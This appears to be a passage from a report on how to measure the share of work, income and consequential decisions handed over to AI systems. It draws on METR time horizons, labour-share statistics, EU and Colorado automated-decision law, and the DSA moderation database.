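METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI progress in hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it as the time people typically take for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the attempts it makes at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

To calculate it, METR has professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt most of its tasks against the clock. It then gives a model several tries at each task and fits a curve that relates success to length:

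p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Requiring greater reliability shortens the horizon a lot. A model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of 2 hours if β is 1, and of 30 minutes if β is 0.5.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, reports a later rise from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then recent models could finish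 tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year.

The growth rate is more certain than the individual values. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and most of the human times for the newest tasks are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

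The difficulty of a task for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the hours it takes people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

#### Why a horizon is not a handover

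A time horizon measures what a model can do in a test, so it would be the same even if no organisation had ever used the model. For tracking purposes, it belongs with exposure scores as a sign of what people might soon hand over to AI systems.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading the horizon as the time an agent can work alone. The tasks come mainly from software and related fields and have clear criteria for success, and the people METR times are more like new hires than staff who know a project well. Doing more tasks doesn't lengthen the horizon, because METR regards 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The office's agent therefore needs to manage only 8-hour jobs to produce 800 human-equivalent hours a week.

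Performance on delegated work can also be far below what the tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon for real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Faisal reports that the real horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of the gap may exist because staff delegate vague or even impossible tasks, which a test would leave out. Even the horizons for real tasks measure only how well AI does the work it gets, not how much work it gets.

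The tests also cover little of the judgement that goes into consequential decisions. METR has started to test some of it, for example by asking models to design evaluations for its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. An organisation can still hand over decisions that AI makes badly, so a short time horizon on judgement tasks does not prove that people still make those decisions.

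### Do hours track influence?

If a director takes one minute to approve the closure of a branch and a clerk spends a 160-hour month filing, a count of hours gives the filing 9,600 times the weight of the closure. If an AI system took over the approval, the office's AI share would rise by about 0.004 percentage points, which is too little to detect given any plausible survey error.

People can likewise keep control of the main choices when AI hours are high. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents run for most of the combined working time, but that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy systems. This is the company's own description, and counting hours could not show whether it is accurate.

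Supervision makes the unit even less reliable. If all ten staff spent the whole week approving the agent's output, the office would still record 400 human hours and an AI share of 11% by running time, whether or not they read what they approved. Their assisted hours would rise to 100%. If the office then abolished the checks and let the agent act alone, assisted hours would drop to zero, even though people would have given up their last chance to intervene.

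Hours are more informative when a monitor divides them by the number of items people have to check. In the example, the staff spend 40 hours on 100 jobs, or 24 minutes each. If the agent's output grew to 1,000 jobs and the total checking time stayed the same, each job would get 2.4 minutes. Few people can assess a day's work in that time, so the fall would be a reason to examine what the reviewers still change. A longer checking time doesn't show that reviewers are using their own judgment, because someone can spend 24 minutes on a report and still accept whatever it recommends.

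## Counting wages and shares of income

A count of hours gives an hour of a director's time the same weight as an hour of a clerk's. Weighting tasks by wage partly corrects this, because employers pay more for work that they value highly or that few people can do. Better-paid tasks then count for more in the AI share. A monitor can also track the labour share, the part of national income that people receive for working.

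### Wages as a weight

With wages as the unit, w in the general formula is what employers pay people for an item. In the example of the director's one-minute branch closure and the clerk's 160 hours of filing, counting hours gave the filing 9,600 times the weight of the closure. If the director earns $300 an hour and the clerk $25, the closure weighs $5 and the filing $4,000, so the ratio falls to 800. This is an improvement, but the weights are still far from reflecting what is at stake for the people who work at the branch.

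Pay depends on scarcity and bargaining as well as responsibility. A benefits officer who decides whether families keep their income may well earn less than a programmer who maintains a shopping site, and weighting by wages would then give the programmer's work more weight.

A monitor also has to fix the weights at a date before the handover. Suppose an office spends $100,000 a month on pay, $20,000 of it for checking invoices, and an AI system takes over the checking for $1,000. Weighted by the old pay, the AI share is 20,000 / 100,000, or 20%, which measures how much paid work AI has replaced. Weighted by current spending, it is only 1,000 / 81,000, or 1.2%, mostly because the AI costs so little.

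### The Iceberg Index

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) applies wage weights to the whole US workforce. It describes 151 million workers in 923 occupations by more than 32,000 skills, and classifies over 13,000 AI tools by the same skills. A skill counts as automatable if tools exist that a language model could use to perform the relevant tasks. Each occupation gets a score between 0 and 100%, based on how important and how common its automatable skills are. Pay and employment determine how much each occupation counts in the total.

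Chopra and colleagues find that AI can perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion. Technology occupations alone account for 2.2%, which they call the Surface Index. The gap is wide even in industrial states. Tennessee scores 1.3% on the Surface Index and 11.6% on the full index, because factories and their suppliers employ many people in administration and finance.

This figure measures exposure, and Chopra and colleagues say that it does not predict job losses or when firms will adopt AI. It is hard to tell whether 11.7% is too high or too low. The method assumes that a skill AI has shown in one occupation carries over to others, which pushes the figure up, but it also leaves out robots and counts only tools already in commercial use, which pushes it down. The catalogue of tools dates from 2025, and AI has improved a lot since.

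The evidence for the index is weaker than it looks. Chopra and colleagues sorted the states into three groups by actual Claude use and again by the Surface Index, and 69% of states landed in the same group both times, compared with about a third by chance. This test covered only the Surface Index, so it gives little support to the larger figure. They also found that GDP, income and unemployment each explain less than 5% of the variation between states in the full index. They concluded that the usual statistics miss hidden exposure, but an index full of errors would correlate just as poorly with those statistics.

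### The labour share in a simple task model

Statisticians calculate the labour share by dividing total pay by the value of output, so they need no list of tasks and no attribution rule. A model in *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) helps explain how the labour share relates to the work machines do.

Production in this model requires a range of tasks, numbered from N − 1 to N. Capital, which includes machines and software, does the tasks up to a point I, and people do the rest. If each task always receives the same fraction of total spending, then:

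labour share = N − I

With N at 1 and I at 0.4, people do the top 60% of the range and receive 60% of income. Automation that moves I to 0.5 cuts their share to 50%. If new tasks that people do better than machines then raise N to 1.1, the labour share returns to 60%. Acemoglu and Restrepo think this is roughly how labour kept its share through earlier waves of automation.

The same rule applies to tasks of unequal size, with the labour share equal to the combined spending weight of the tasks left to people. The rest of income goes to capital of every kind, so we can't use the labour share to distinguish AI systems from forklift trucks.

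#### When spending responds to prices

Spending shares are rarely fixed. The model's general version adds σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one task with another when prices change:

labour share = 1 / (1 + ((1 − Γ) / Γ) × q^(1 − σ))

Here Γ is the share of tasks that people do, adjusted for productivity, and q is the cost of getting work done by capital relative to labour. Suppose people do half the tasks and capital becomes ten times cheaper, so that q falls from 1 to 0.1:

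| σ | How firms respond | Labour share before | Labour share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | They still need every task and substitute little | 50% | 76% |
| 1 | They keep spending shares fixed | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | They shift heavily towards the cheap tasks | 50% | 9% |

People do the same half of the tasks in every row. In practice, such a large price change would probably lead firms to automate more tasks, which would make the labour share even harder to interpret. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2024) assume a σ of 0.5 in *Tasks At Work*. At that value, if capital became ten times cheaper and people went from doing 50% of tasks to 30%, the labour share would rise from 50% to 58%. Anyone who tracked only the labour share would wrongly conclude that people were doing more of the tasks.

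### What the US labour share reads now

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share for businesses outside farming at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

Most of the fall in U.S. workers' share of national income predates today's AI. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts a decline of 13.5 percentage points from 66.2% at the end of 1960. Most readings since 2010 are between 54% and 57%, so about 9 to 12 points of the decline came before language models were widely used. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) found that over the previous three decades automation had displaced workers faster than before, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks had appeared more slowly.

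Scheid (2026), at S&P Global, attributes some of the latest decline in the labour share to AI adoption. That may be right, but the share can also fall when there is no change in who does the work, because it equals labour costs per unit of output divided by the price of that output. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics release of September 2026, unit labour costs in the business sector rose at an annual rate of 1.2% in the second quarter, while prices rose at 7.4%. That gap takes about 0.8 percentage points off the labour share in three months, and much of the gap came from a burst of inflation.

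#### Measurement faults

In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the third-quarter labor share at 53.0%, and a month later it cut this to 52.7%. That routine revision was a third as large as the drop over the whole previous year, which was about 0.9 points based on the annual change of −1.6% in the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). The November release also changed figures as far back as 2021.

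Accounts don't show how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work and how much is a return on capital. The Bureau assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. Suppose a consultant works 2,000 hours a year and makes $200,000, largely because AI agents do most of the work. If employees in that sector earn $40 an hour, the statistics record $80,000 of labour income and $120,000 of capital income. If the consultant took a job at the same total pay, all $200,000 would count as labour income. A shift towards one-person firms that run on AI could therefore change the labour share even if everyone's income stayed the same.

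The series covers only the business sector, which produces about 77% of GDP. It excludes general government, so it would not capture the effect of a ministry replacing half its staff with AI.

Estimates of workers' share of US income depend on the series used. Greg Ip of the *Wall Street Journal* calculated that workers received 51% of gross domestic income in the first quarter of 2026, according to the socialist news site WSWS (2026). The Bureau's figure for that quarter was 53.7% at the time. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports 54.7% of national income for the second quarter. Kulveit and colleagues, using another dataset, describe the US labour share as stable at around 60% for over a century. A monitor should pick one series and follow its changes, because comparing figures from different series could show a rise or fall that never happened.

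### When AI gets cheaper

Any unit based on current spending can fall when AI prices fall, even if AI systems are making more decisions. Suppose a bank buys 1,000 decisions from an AI system at $1 each, and its staff make another 1,000 at $9 each. The AI's price then falls to $0.10 and the bank buys 5,000 decisions from it, so the bank's spending on AI decisions drops from $1,000 to $500.

| | Before | After |
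|---|---|---|
| Price per AI decision | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| AI decisions | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Spending on AI | $1,000 | $500 |
| Spending on human decisions | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| AI share of spending | 10% | 5% |
| AI share of decisions | 50% | 83% |

The AI makes five times as many decisions, but the bank spends half as much on it. If spending shares were fixed, the bank would have bought ten times as many decisions and its spending would have stayed level.

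#### Does the AI share of GDP escape this?

Kulveit and colleagues' proposed measure, the AI share of GDP, has the same problem if it is computed simply as the AI industry's share. GDP values output at market prices, so when the AI supplier's sales to the bank fall from $1,000 to $500, the measure falls even though AI is taking on more decisions. The bank's savings show up as higher profits or as lower prices for its customers. The measure can also rise before AI decides anything, because building a data centre adds to GDP during construction.

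Statisticians usually deal with price changes by valuing everything at the prices of one year. At the old prices, the AI share of the bank's decision-making rises from 10% to 5,000 / 14,000, or 36%. At the new prices, it rises from 1% to 5%. Constant prices give the right direction, but the final share is about seven times as high at the old prices as at the new ones. This method also requires a price for an AI decision of constant quality, which is hard to define when each new model decides differently from the last.

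Another option is to value each AI decision at the $9 a person would have cost. The AI share is then $45,000 / $54,000, or 83%, the same as in a plain count because every decision has the same weight. This removes the effect of AI's price. But it values the 4,000 extra decisions at $36,000, and the bank might never have paid people to make them.

### Why wages might track power

Despite these faults, wages are worth watching. Kulveit and colleagues point out that workers can pressure employers by striking, and that unions lose this leverage once AI can replace their members. Wages also fund most of what people buy, and US consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so lower wages would weaken people's influence over what firms produce. Governments also depend on taxing wages, and a monitor could track this dependence directly by measuring the share of public revenue that comes from taxes on pay.

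But workers have leverage because employers need them, and high pay does not guarantee that they are needed. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes an economy in which workers can be highly paid without being needed. In this model, artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing resources. AI systems eventually take on all the work that growth depends on, though people may still do some of it alongside them, or work in areas such as hospitality and the arts.

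Wages in this economy stay above zero because compute is scarce and has other uses, but they cannot exceed the value of the compute that would replace the worker. If replicating an accountant's work takes compute that could otherwise produce $60,000 of output a year, nobody will pay the accountant more than $60,000.

The labour share does go to zero. Suppose it would take 100 units of compute to replicate everyone's work. When the economy has another 100 units in its data centres, workers can receive at most 100/200, or 50%, of income. When it has 9,900 units, they can receive at most 1%, even if no one's pay has been cut.

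Restrepo also shows that total wages would end up higher than before AGI. The argument is that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produce today, so a competitive economy has to pay workers as a whole at least that much. The argument fails if they also need land or energy that AI systems compete for, although Restrepo expects AGI to expand the supply of both. Workers in some occupations can still lose while total wages rise.

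If half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in Restrepo's AGI economy living standards would not noticeably change. A general strike there would give workers little leverage, even if they had been well paid. Rising average pay is therefore poor evidence that people have kept their influence, and a falling labour share is a better warning that they are losing it.

### Income without wages

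In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people who lose their wages need not lose power, because they will still own capital and AI systems can invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to people. If they do earn wages, developers can quickly make more of them, which may push those wages down to subsistence, and governments can tax whatever is left. Davidson also sees no competitive pressure for AI systems to own capital, since a human owner can compete just as well by letting them make money unsupervised. On this view, the labour share could fall to zero while the human share of income stayed close to 100%.

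This is a strong objection to treating the labour share as a measure of humanity's total income, but it has much less bearing on how most people would fare. Davidson concedes that only a small fraction of people would own much of the capital, and that economic power would probably become highly concentrated.

Suppose 100 people earn equal wages that add up to 60% of income, and ten of them own all the capital. The ten owners receive 46% of income and the other ninety receive 54%. If the labour share falls to zero, the owners receive everything. Humans receive 100% of income before and after, but the other ninety have lost their income and any influence that came with it.

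Redistribution could prevent this. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land and sharing the returns. But the ninety would then depend on a government that no longer needs their work or their taxes, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

How much a falling labour share matters depends on how widely people own capital. A monitor should publish a measure of capital ownership alongside the labour share, such as the proportion of households that could live on their capital income. Even this measure would capture income rather than control, because shareholders seldom run the companies they own.

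### Why wages move late

Official pay figures arrive weeks after the quarter ends, and revisions take longer. But the main delays come earlier, because employers can respond to AI by hiring fewer people long before they cut anyone's pay. The fall in young workers' employment in occupations where AI mainly automates work may be an example.

Restrepo's model gives a deeper reason. Suppose an underwriter gathers information, prices risks and approves large policies, and AI learns to do the first two tasks. If every large policy still needs the underwriter's approval and the insurer can now prepare far more of them, the underwriter's pay may go up. It is certain to drop only when AI can also do the approvals. By then AI has taken over all three tasks, and someone tracking the underwriter's pay would have had no warning and might even have been falsely reassured.

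That happens when progress in AI methods sets the pace of automation and firms adopt each advance at once. If a shortage of compute sets the pace instead, firms automate gradually. Pay for a given skill dips each time a task is automated and then recovers, while total wages rise throughout the transition. Total wages would therefore give no warning, although the labour share would eventually fall.

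A measure based on pay can also miss a handover completely, because pay is usually set by the job a person holds. A loan officer who used to judge each application but now approves whatever the AI system recommends still draws the same salary. The officer's decisions have passed to the AI, but the whole salary still counts as labour income.

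## Counting decisions

A count of decisions could reveal a handover that the loan officer's unchanged salary hides. Decisions are also the unit closest to the worry about gradual disempowerment. The difficulty is that no standard list of decisions exists to match O*NET's list of tasks, so a monitor's builders have to make four choices before they can use the general formula:

1. Say what one decision is.
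2. Set the threshold above which a decision is consequential.
3. Choose the attribution rule, which sets a.
4. Choose the weights, w.

Suppose a letting agency receives 1,000 applications for 100 flats. Its software rejects 700 outright and ranks the remaining 300. Staff pick 100 tenants from the ranking and turn down the other 200. The software also books 9,000 viewings, and staff decide on 20 evictions without it.

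| How the monitor counts | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| One decision per application, with credit only for outright rejections | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |
| One decision per flat | 0 / 100 | 0% |
| Per application, plus viewings | 9,700 / 10,000 | 97% |
| Per application, with half credit for ranking | 850 / 1,000 | 85% |
| Per application, with full credit for ranking | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100% |
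| Per application, plus evictions with a weight of 1 | 700 / 1,020 | 69% |
| Per application, plus evictions with a weight of 50 | 700 / 2,000 | 35% |

### What counts as one decision

A workable definition of a decision is one outcome settled for one person or organisation at one time. Checking an applicant's income and calling their former landlord are then steps in a single decision, and managers can't change the count by splitting an approval into stages.

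The choice matters as much in real data. In its *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), Google lists its actions on Search at several levels, because it sometimes removes a single web address and sometimes acts against a whole domain. In the first half of 2025, automated systems detected 99.8% of the 39 million domains it acted against, mostly for spam. They detected only 0.4% of the 2.4 billion addresses it removed, nearly all of them for infringing intellectual property. One domain can contain thousands of addresses, but if we count each domain and each address as one item, the automated share of detection is 2%.

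YouTube's total has a similar problem. Google restricted 252,703 YouTube accounts in those six months, but its total for YouTube includes 9.7 million videos and posts that it removed by terminating their channels. Under the definition above, terminating a channel is one decision, however many videos and posts it removes.

Records also tend to cover only one kind of outcome. Online platforms in the EU have to report the posts they restrict, but leaving a post up is also a decision, and it produces no report. At the letting agency, the software made 700 of the 900 refusals and none of the 100 acceptances. Anyone who saw only the refusals would put the AI share of decisions at 78% instead of 70%.

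### Which decisions are consequential

Laws on automated decisions offer ready-made thresholds. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a decision that has legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly affects him or her". The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. This threshold is flexible, but someone has to judge whether each type of decision meets it, and two monitors could easily disagree.

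Colorado's law sorts decisions by subject, which is easier to apply. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions made from 1 January 2027 about a person's access to any of seven areas:

- education;
- employment;
- housing;
- financial and lending services;
- insurance;
- health care;
- essential government services and public benefits.

The act leaves out "low-stakes or routine decisions", including routine scheduling, so the agency's 9,000 viewings would not count. It also leaves out "advertising, marketing, differentiated product recommendations, search, or content moderation", as well as activities related to fraud-prevention technology. Some of these exclusions are questionable as a guide to which decisions are consequential, because a bank that freezes a customer's account on suspicion of fraud may do more harm than one that refuses a customer a credit card.

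The records produced under the act will also cover less than its list of areas does. Most of the act's duties don't apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except in employment decisions. Insurers subject to an existing Colorado law on predictive models already count as complying. A monitor could use the seven areas as its threshold, but it would need other data for much of health care and insurance.

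Both laws protect individuals, so neither threshold would cover decisions about a merger or a city's budget. A monitor needs a threshold in money or in the number of people affected to count those.

### Three legal rules for attribution

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing". Under a literal reading, only the 700 rejections count as decisions made by the letting agency's software. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal overview, points out that much automated decision-making supplements human judgement, and that such systems appear to fall outside the rule.

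The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed part of this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA refused to disclose how it had weighted her data and argued that its clients made the decisions. The CJEU held that the score itself is a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection, because the lender generally can't explain a score that another company calculated.

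This rule comes closer to measuring effective authority because it depends on what happens after the score arrives. But the finding about German banks concerned low scores and refusals, so it doesn't show that a high score determines an approval. One score can also go to several lenders. If three banks refuse the same applicant because of it, a monitor should record three refusals and attribute them all to the score.

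Colorado's rule is much broader. It applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is "a non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. All 1,000 of the letting agency's applications would probably count.

The table applies the three rules to four ways of using software. The entries are readings of the legal texts, and a court might disagree with some of them.

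| What the software does | GDPR, read literally | GDPR after the SCHUFA ruling | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects applicants without human involvement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Produces a score that staff almost always follow | No | Yes | Yes |
| Produces a score that staff weigh against other evidence | No | Probably not | Usually |
| Summarises files without scoring or recommending | No | No | No |

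A monitor could adopt any of these rules, but its results would not be comparable with those obtained under another. The rules are also yes-or-no tests, so under Colorado's rule a score that changes the outcome of one case in ten counts as much as one that determines the outcome of every case. A monitor also can't tell from the legal wording whether the staff's approval is real.

The rules are still changing. Colorado published interim draft regulations in October 2026 that include a presumption about when a system materially influences a decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the presumption should be narrower. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's, but with "vastly different thresholds",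 according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. In Europe, a package called the Digital Omnibus included a proposal to weaken Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states dropped the proposal. A monitor should therefore write out its rule in full, because if it referred only to "the law", an amendment could change the measured AI share.

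None of these rules separates AI from simpler software. A few lines of code that reject everyone below a certain income would count as automated processing under the GDPR and could fall under Colorado's definition too. To report AI's share of decisions, a monitor has to record what kind of system made or influenced each one.

### Choosing weights

Money is a natural weight for loans and contracts, but it works badly for an eviction or a school place. Other candidates are the number of people affected, how long the effects last and how hard they are to reverse. Any conversion between them is a value judgement, and the result depends heavily on it. At the letting agency, the AI share is 58% if an eviction has 10 times the weight of an application, and 14% if it has 200 times the weight.

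Unlike decisions are often better reported separately. The agency could report that software settled 70% of applications and no evictions. Those two figures are more informative than any weighted average of them, and nobody has to agree on how much an eviction should count relative to an application. Weights are still useful within a single type of decision, such as loans, which differ mainly in size.

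### The EU's record of content moderation

The largest test case comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online platforms that restrict a user's content to give the user a "statement of reasons" and file a copy in a public database. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) explains that each statement must include the restriction, the grounds for it, and whether the platform used automation to find the content and to make the decision.

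*Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what a decision record should preserve, notes that every published statement identifies the platform and whether the decision was automated. Few public sources give both facts for individual decisions.

In September 2026, the home page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,804,771,378 statements from the previous 180 days, and 43% of the decisions, or about 1.6 billion, were fully automated. That percentage is a much narrower measure than the share of decisions about what Europeans may say online that machines now make.

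#### One shopping service dominates

Most of the statements concern product listings. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci found in *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) that Google Shopping filed 67.8% of all statements in the first 100 days. Kieran Maynard, who built a public tool for querying the data, finds in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that Google Shopping still files the large majority of statements, and warns that almost any total across platforms mainly counts Google Shopping's.

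Suppose Google Shopping still accounts for about 68% of all decisions. If Google labelled all of those decisions as fully automated, the overall automated share would be at least 68%, whatever the other 366 active platforms did. If it labelled none of them that way, the overall share could not exceed 32%. One company's labelling could therefore change the overall share more than any plausible change in how Europe's social networks moderate posts.

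Few of these decisions seem to matter much individually. Google reported 2.6 billion actions on Shopping in the first half of 2025 and put 92% of them in a category called "Data Defect". It restricted only 4,666 Shopping accounts. Shopping had about 50 times as many total actions as YouTube, but YouTube had 54 times as many account restrictions, which are more likely to take away someone's income.

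The total is also volatile. The European Commission's six-month count was 2.2 billion in mid-June 2026, so it rose by about 70% in roughly three months. All fifty statements on one page of search results from the Commission's database in mid-August came from Amazon's store or Google Shopping. A surge in removed product listings would look the same in the total as a surge in removed political speech.

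Colorado's threshold would exclude nearly all of this, because the act doesn't treat content moderation as a consequential decision. That excludes too much for tracking gradual disempowerment. Papaevangelou and Votta describe moderation as part of platforms' political power, since it shapes how information circulates and how citizens form opinions. A monitor could follow one platform and one category at a time, such as a large social network's statements about elections. However, the statements contain no personal data and don't link to the content, so outsiders can't check how much was at stake in any decision.

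#### Two sets of figures that conflict

The platforms also publish summary reports on the same moderation work, so researchers can check the database against them. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two for the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. It uses 630 million statements from the second half of 2025, the first period after the Commission standardised the reports.

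The table shows how many actions each platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms. The two columns should match.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
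| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The figures on automation conflict too. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled no statements as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its statements as not automated, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X usually acted on the day the content appeared. For advertisements on YouTube, the two sources give almost the same number of actions but very different numbers of automated ones.

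Pinterest shows how much the AI share can depend on the attribution rule. It described about 99% of its decisions in the database as partially automated, but its own report gave very high levels of full automation. Pinterest's AI share is close to zero if a partially automated decision counts as 0 and nearly 100% if it counts as 1. Counting it as 1 also raises the combined share for all eight platforms by about 27 percentage points.

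Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams or workflows produce the two sets of figures, and that platforms interpret "solely", "partially" and "non-automated" differently. They recommend that the Commission define these terms more precisely. Their comparison can't show which set is right, because nobody outside the companies has seen the underlying decisions.

The audit also casts doubt on earlier results from the same data. Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million statements from these eight platforms in 2023 and 2024 and concluded that the platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. That may be true, but their conclusion relies on the platforms' own labels. The 43% figure for the whole database also relies on those labels, so it is weak evidence even for the narrow thing it measures.

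### Registers of systems

Several governments require organisations to disclose their use of AI or automated decisions, but most of these disclosures list systems or types of decision, not how many decisions each system makes.

US federal agencies publish inventories that list each of their AI use cases and its purpose. They flag uses as high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. UK public bodies publish algorithmic transparency records, which describe a tool, its role in a decision process and the human oversight. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act will have to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make, or substantially contribute to, using personal information.

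Suppose a council has one tool that ranks 40 grant applications a year and another that issues 400,000 parking fines. Each is one entry in a register. If the council scraps the grant tool and doubles the number of automated fines, the register shrinks from two entries to one while the number of automated decisions nearly doubles.

Registers are still useful for finding where to look. They could be used to count decisions if each entry also gave the number of decisions made per year and the number that took effect without human review.

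Colorado's act will generate much of the data for such a count, but not a published total. Organisations must explain a system's role to anyone who suffers an adverse outcome, usually within 30 days, and keep compliance records for at least three years. The attorney general's annual report, due from January 2028, must cover enforcement actions, not decisions.

#### Narrower counts

Some counts of a single type of decision are better designed than the big totals. For example, Google reports how many legal complaints about content it processed with no human involvement. In the first half of 2025, these made up 616,632 of 935,387 complaints on Maps (66%) and 221,631 of 741,820 on YouTube (30%). The definition is clear, and the total includes both the complaints Google rejected and those it upheld.

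US mortgage data come close to what a monitor needs for lending. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, larger lenders report individual applications, the outcome and any automated underwriting system they used. They also report the system's result, but the public files leave it out, so researchers outside government can't use them to calculate an override rate, the share of recommendations that people change or reject.

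### Decisions that set the rules

A count of individual cases gives almost no weight to the decisions that govern them. Suppose the letting agency's software rejects anyone who earns less than 2.5 times the rent, and the agency raises the minimum to three times. That change is one decision among 1,001, but it makes the software reject 150 applicants who would otherwise have been ranked.

A monitor can weight such a decision by its effect on later ones:

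w = n × d × v

Here n is the number of later decisions that the rule governs in a given period, d is the share of those decisions that the rule changes, and v is their average weight. For the new minimum, w is 1,000 × 0.15 × 1, or 150. When software applies the rule, the agency can measure d by running last year's applications under both versions of the rule. The value of w belongs in a separate series, since adding it to the total for the applications would count the same outcomes twice.

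How much of a decision to attribute to software also depends on who set the criteria. If a manager chose the minimum income and the software only applies it, the 700 rejections follow a human policy. If the software learned its own criteria from past tenancies, much more of the judgement has passed to it. The table of the agency's decisions shows 70% in both cases, so a monitor should ask who set the criteria as well as who applied them.

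Papaevangelou and Votta found that platforms applied 99% of moderation decisions uniformly across the EU and its close partners in the European Economic Area. A single change to a platform's policy may therefore alter what people can post in some thirty countries. The EU database records only the resulting removals, not who or what wrote the policy.

Data on rule changes are scarce, but software companies often log the changes. Colorado's act requires developers to keep version identifiers and changelogs for the systems it covers. These records would at least date each change, but developers don't have to publish them.

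### Boardroom decisions

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, but this measure has no comparable data source. Laws on automated decisions don't cover a company's choice to close a factory or buy a competitor. Board minutes usually record what the directors resolved, which is evidence of formal authority, but they seldom show whether an AI system suggested the purchase or ruled out the alternatives before the meeting.

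A company could create the missing record with little effort, because boards make few major decisions. For each one, the company secretary could note who first proposed it, who drafted the options, what any AI system recommended and whether the board agreed. Directors might resist this, particularly if the notes could be disclosed in a lawsuit, so voluntary records would probably come from the companies with the least to hide.

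The small numbers also limit what a percentage can show. If a board makes 12 major decisions a year, reclassifying one moves the AI share by about 8 percentage points. A monitor would learn more from reading the 12 entries than from calculating a percentage. A share would be meaningful across several hundred companies, provided they all used the same list of decisions, such as acquisitions, closures, top appointments and budgets above a fixed sum.

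## Finding out whether a person or the AI decided

A signature on a decision shows who approved it, but not whether that person weighed the alternatives or would have noticed if the AI's recommendation had been wrong. A monitor needs these facts to set *a*, the degree to which AI decided an item, and can't get them from legal attribution rules. Economists, engineers and political scientists worked on similar problems long before today's AI, and their ideas help a monitor decide which evidence to collect.

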